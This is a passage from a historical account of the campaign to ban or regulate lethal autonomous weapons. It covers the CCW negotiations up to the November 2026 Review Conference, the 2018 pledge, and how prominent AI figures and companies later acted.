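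This was an awkward answer for the campaign. Koenders read the letter accurately, agreed with its warnings, and treated its lack of a specific demand as a reason for more discussion. He could not have done that with the 2015 letter, which called for a specific measure. His rejection of weapons outside meaningful human control brought him close to the campaign in principle but did not commit him to a treaty.

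Other governments' replies from those months were to different letters. Julie Bishop, Australia's foreign minister, replied to the Australian researchers' letter of November 2017 that it was premature to support a preemptive ban, according to UNSW's *Open Letter to PM of Australia*. The UK Ministry of Defence (2017) wrote to UNA-UK and Article 36, which had sent their own letter to the foreign secretary, that it fully supported the GGE's renewed mandate.

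Australia's delegation told the group that people had described autonomous weapons as a third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear weapons (Australian Mission in Geneva, *LAWS GGE 13-17 November 2017*, 2017). This wording may have come from the founders' letter, which used the phrase "third revolution in warfare", but the 2015 letter is a more likely source because it contains the comparison with gunpowder.

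### From a preemptive ban to prohibitions and regulations

At the end of 2018 Wareham still said that the future of humanity depended on "a preemptive ban on killer robots". But the campaign had already begun to support a proposal by Austria, Brazil and Chile for a binding treaty that would guarantee "meaningful human control" over a weapon's critical functions of selecting and attacking targets. In a statement to the CCW's annual meeting, Human Rights Watch (2018) welcomed this proposal and Morocco's call for a ban.

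The two demands overlap, because a state that must keep meaningful human control cannot use a weapon that lacks it. But the newer wording is broader than a ban on fully autonomous weapons, because a duty of human control would also govern how armed forces use weapons that fall just short of full autonomy.

By December 2021, when the CCW's next Review Conference ended, the newer wording was common among the campaign's members. UNA-UK wrote then of "new international law to ensure meaningful human control over the use of force". Many states came to support what diplomats call the two-tier approach. The Arms Control Association's *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* explains that under this approach states would prohibit systems that cannot be used in accordance with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, and would strictly regulate the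 rest. States still disagree about how much predictability and control is enough, and therefore about which systems to prohibit.

Human Rights Watch took a version of this position in a 2025 report. According to the summary in Edwards (2026), *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, written for Newsweek, the report called for a treaty to prohibit weapons that operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people, and to regulate other autonomous systems. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, describes its policy as a call for "new international law to ensure human control over force". It still uses the old slogan in its website menus, which appear on the page *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* and ask visitors to sign a petition for "a treaty banning killer robots".

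One reason for the change is diplomatic, because a government that relies on some autonomy in, for example, air defence can accept regulation more easily than a ban. The word "preemptive" had also become harder to use. By September 2026, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) cited growing reports that armed forces were already deploying autonomous weapons. These reports need care, since a system that suggests targets to a human operator is not a fully autonomous weapon. But a campaign that believes them can hardly keep asking for a ban before first use.

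The change also brought the campaign's demand a little closer to the founders' request for protection against "misuse", though nothing suggests that the founders prompted it.

### Eight more years in the CCW

Klare (2022) reported in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that the 2021 Review Conference ended on 17 December without binding controls. Russia, India and the United States were among the states that doubted the need for a treaty, according to Al Arabiya English's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). Clare Conboy of Stop Killer Robots said the outcome suited a "minority of militarized states". She expected countries such as New Zealand or Austria to begin negotiations outside the UN, but five years later both were still trying to start them inside the CCW.

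In 2023 states gave the GGE the more concrete task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting possible contents without deciding whether they would be legally binding. The Netherlands chaired the work and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 states declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft, and a year later the number had passed 70.

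Support had therefore grown much since 2017, when 22 states favoured a ban, although willingness to negotiate on a draft is a weaker commitment than backing a ban. The consensus rule had not changed. The group finished its three years of work in the early hours of 5 September 2026, and Human Rights Watch called its final report "significantly watered down".

### The Review Conference of November 2026

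The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that the CCW start negotiations aimed at a legally binding protocol by 2028. A few days before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had warned that failure would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

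In a working paper dated 4 November, the United States proposed instead that the GGE work for another five years on a non-binding instrument. American officials argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and that states could adopt and update non-binding rules faster as the technology changed. They also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. This last argument has some force against a ban on every autonomous weapon, but less against the two-tier approach, which would let states keep systems they can use lawfully.

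By the campaign's count, most governments at the conference disagreed with Washington. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the tally halfway through the week, and Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also puts the number at around 100, out of 128 High Contracting Parties. The campaign counted 130 supporting countries worldwide, presumably including governments that had declared their support in other forums or do not belong to the CCW.

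Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, which drew on reports by Politico and NPR, Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, so the delegates continued informally to get around its veto. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts.

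*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last two days. It appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for international law on these weapons, so it is not a neutral source, but news agencies confirm the main points. By Thursday evening delegates had put every operative part of the seven countries' proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday afternoon a new draft provided for a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. The supporters of a treaty then gave up one phrase after another. They first replaced the protocol with an instrument that had binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then gave up the presumption too.

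At about two on Saturday morning, the draft committed states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions, and an hour and a half later neither was in the text. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

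After four in the morning on 21 November, the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have two years to do this, starting in 2027, and the Group of Governmental Experts is to report back in 2028. They did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, described the decision as a beginning. In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he said that states had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument", and confirmed that they had chosen "elaborate" because some objected to "negotiate". He expected the talks to determine which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which ones states could regulate. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision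 a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that the glass might be half empty.

Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and complained that it did not lead clearly to a binding treaty. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay put "civilians and humanity at risk". Paul Hannon, who in 2017 had pointed delegates to the landmine and cluster munition treaties, commented under Løvold's article that the CCW had achieved "nothing of substance since 1995" and that it was time to look elsewhere. His criticism is a little unfair, since in 2003 states agreed on a protocol on explosives left behind after a war, but it is reasonable when applied to autonomous weapons.

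Løvold concluded that Russia and the United States had got what they wanted. This seems right for Russia, but the United States had asked for five years and an explicitly non-binding result. It got two years, and whether the result would be binding was left open. The new task also goes further than the 2023 one, since states are now supposed to produce an instrument, not just its elements. But a single state can still block the instrument at the end, and the states that objected to the word "negotiate" have given no sign that they will accept a binding text in 2028.

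### The 2018 pledge

In July 2018, the Future of Life Institute published a pledge at the IJCAI conference in Stockholm. Its signers promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which they described as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. The founders' letter had contained no such promise. More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge by the time it was announced.

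Many of the best-known founders from 2017 signed, including Musk, Hassabis, Suleyman, Russell, Bengio and Schmidhuber. Google DeepMind and Gariepy's Clearpath Robotics signed as organisations, an option the 2017 letter had not offered. The signers also called on governments to create "strong international norms, regulations and laws" against the weapons. This is firmer than the founders' request for "means", but governments could satisfy either request without a complete ban.

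The pledge is a public promise. Nobody monitors compliance, and a signer who breaks it risks only embarrassment. A company can also sell a great deal to armed forces without breaking it, including weapons that a human operator controls.

### What the best-known signatories did

Of the signatories' companies, Musk's have come closest to doing what the letters opposed. In February 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that SpaceX and his AI company xAI had entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Entering the contest did not conflict with the founders' letter, which placed no duty on its signatories. It is hard to reconcile with the 2015 letter, in which Musk joined the call for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, although that was also a demand on governments.

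Whether it broke the 2018 pledge depends on what the drones would do after the spoken order. Musk could say he had kept his word if a person chose each target and the software only steered the aircraft. But if the swarm were to find and attack targets itself, he would be taking part in the kind of development he had pledged not to join. He signed as an individual and his companies did not sign, but that is a weak defence because he runs them.

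In June 2018, after its staff protested against Project Maven, Hassabis's employer, Google, published principles for AI that ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. It removed that commitment in February 2025. Hassabis announced the revised principles in a blog post written with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They argued that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

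Google's old commitment covered far more than autonomous weapons, and dropping it is not the same as building them. The change therefore broke neither the 2017 letter nor the 2018 pledge. But it made the pledge more important, because DeepMind and Hassabis had both signed it and Google's own rules no longer excluded such weapons. The change is also in some tension with the support for a ban that DeepMind affirmed at the GGE in 2017.

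Suleyman left Google in 2022 and has led Microsoft's consumer AI business since March 2024. He has kept warning about autonomous weapons, and in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023) he described cheap autonomous drones as one way AI could put great destructive power into many hands. Microsoft also supplies armed forces, and in April 2025 an employee interrupted him on stage to protest against the company's sales of AI to the Israeli military. Microsoft said the following month that it had so far found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Selling cloud computing and AI services to an army does not in itself breach the 2018 pledge, and the protest did not concern a weapon that Suleyman's division had made.

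Russell and Walsh have both continued to argue for a treaty. Russell devoted one of his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures to AI in warfare. In June 2022 Russia barred Walsh from the country, and he thought the likely reason was his public criticism of its claims to be using AI in landmines in Ukraine.
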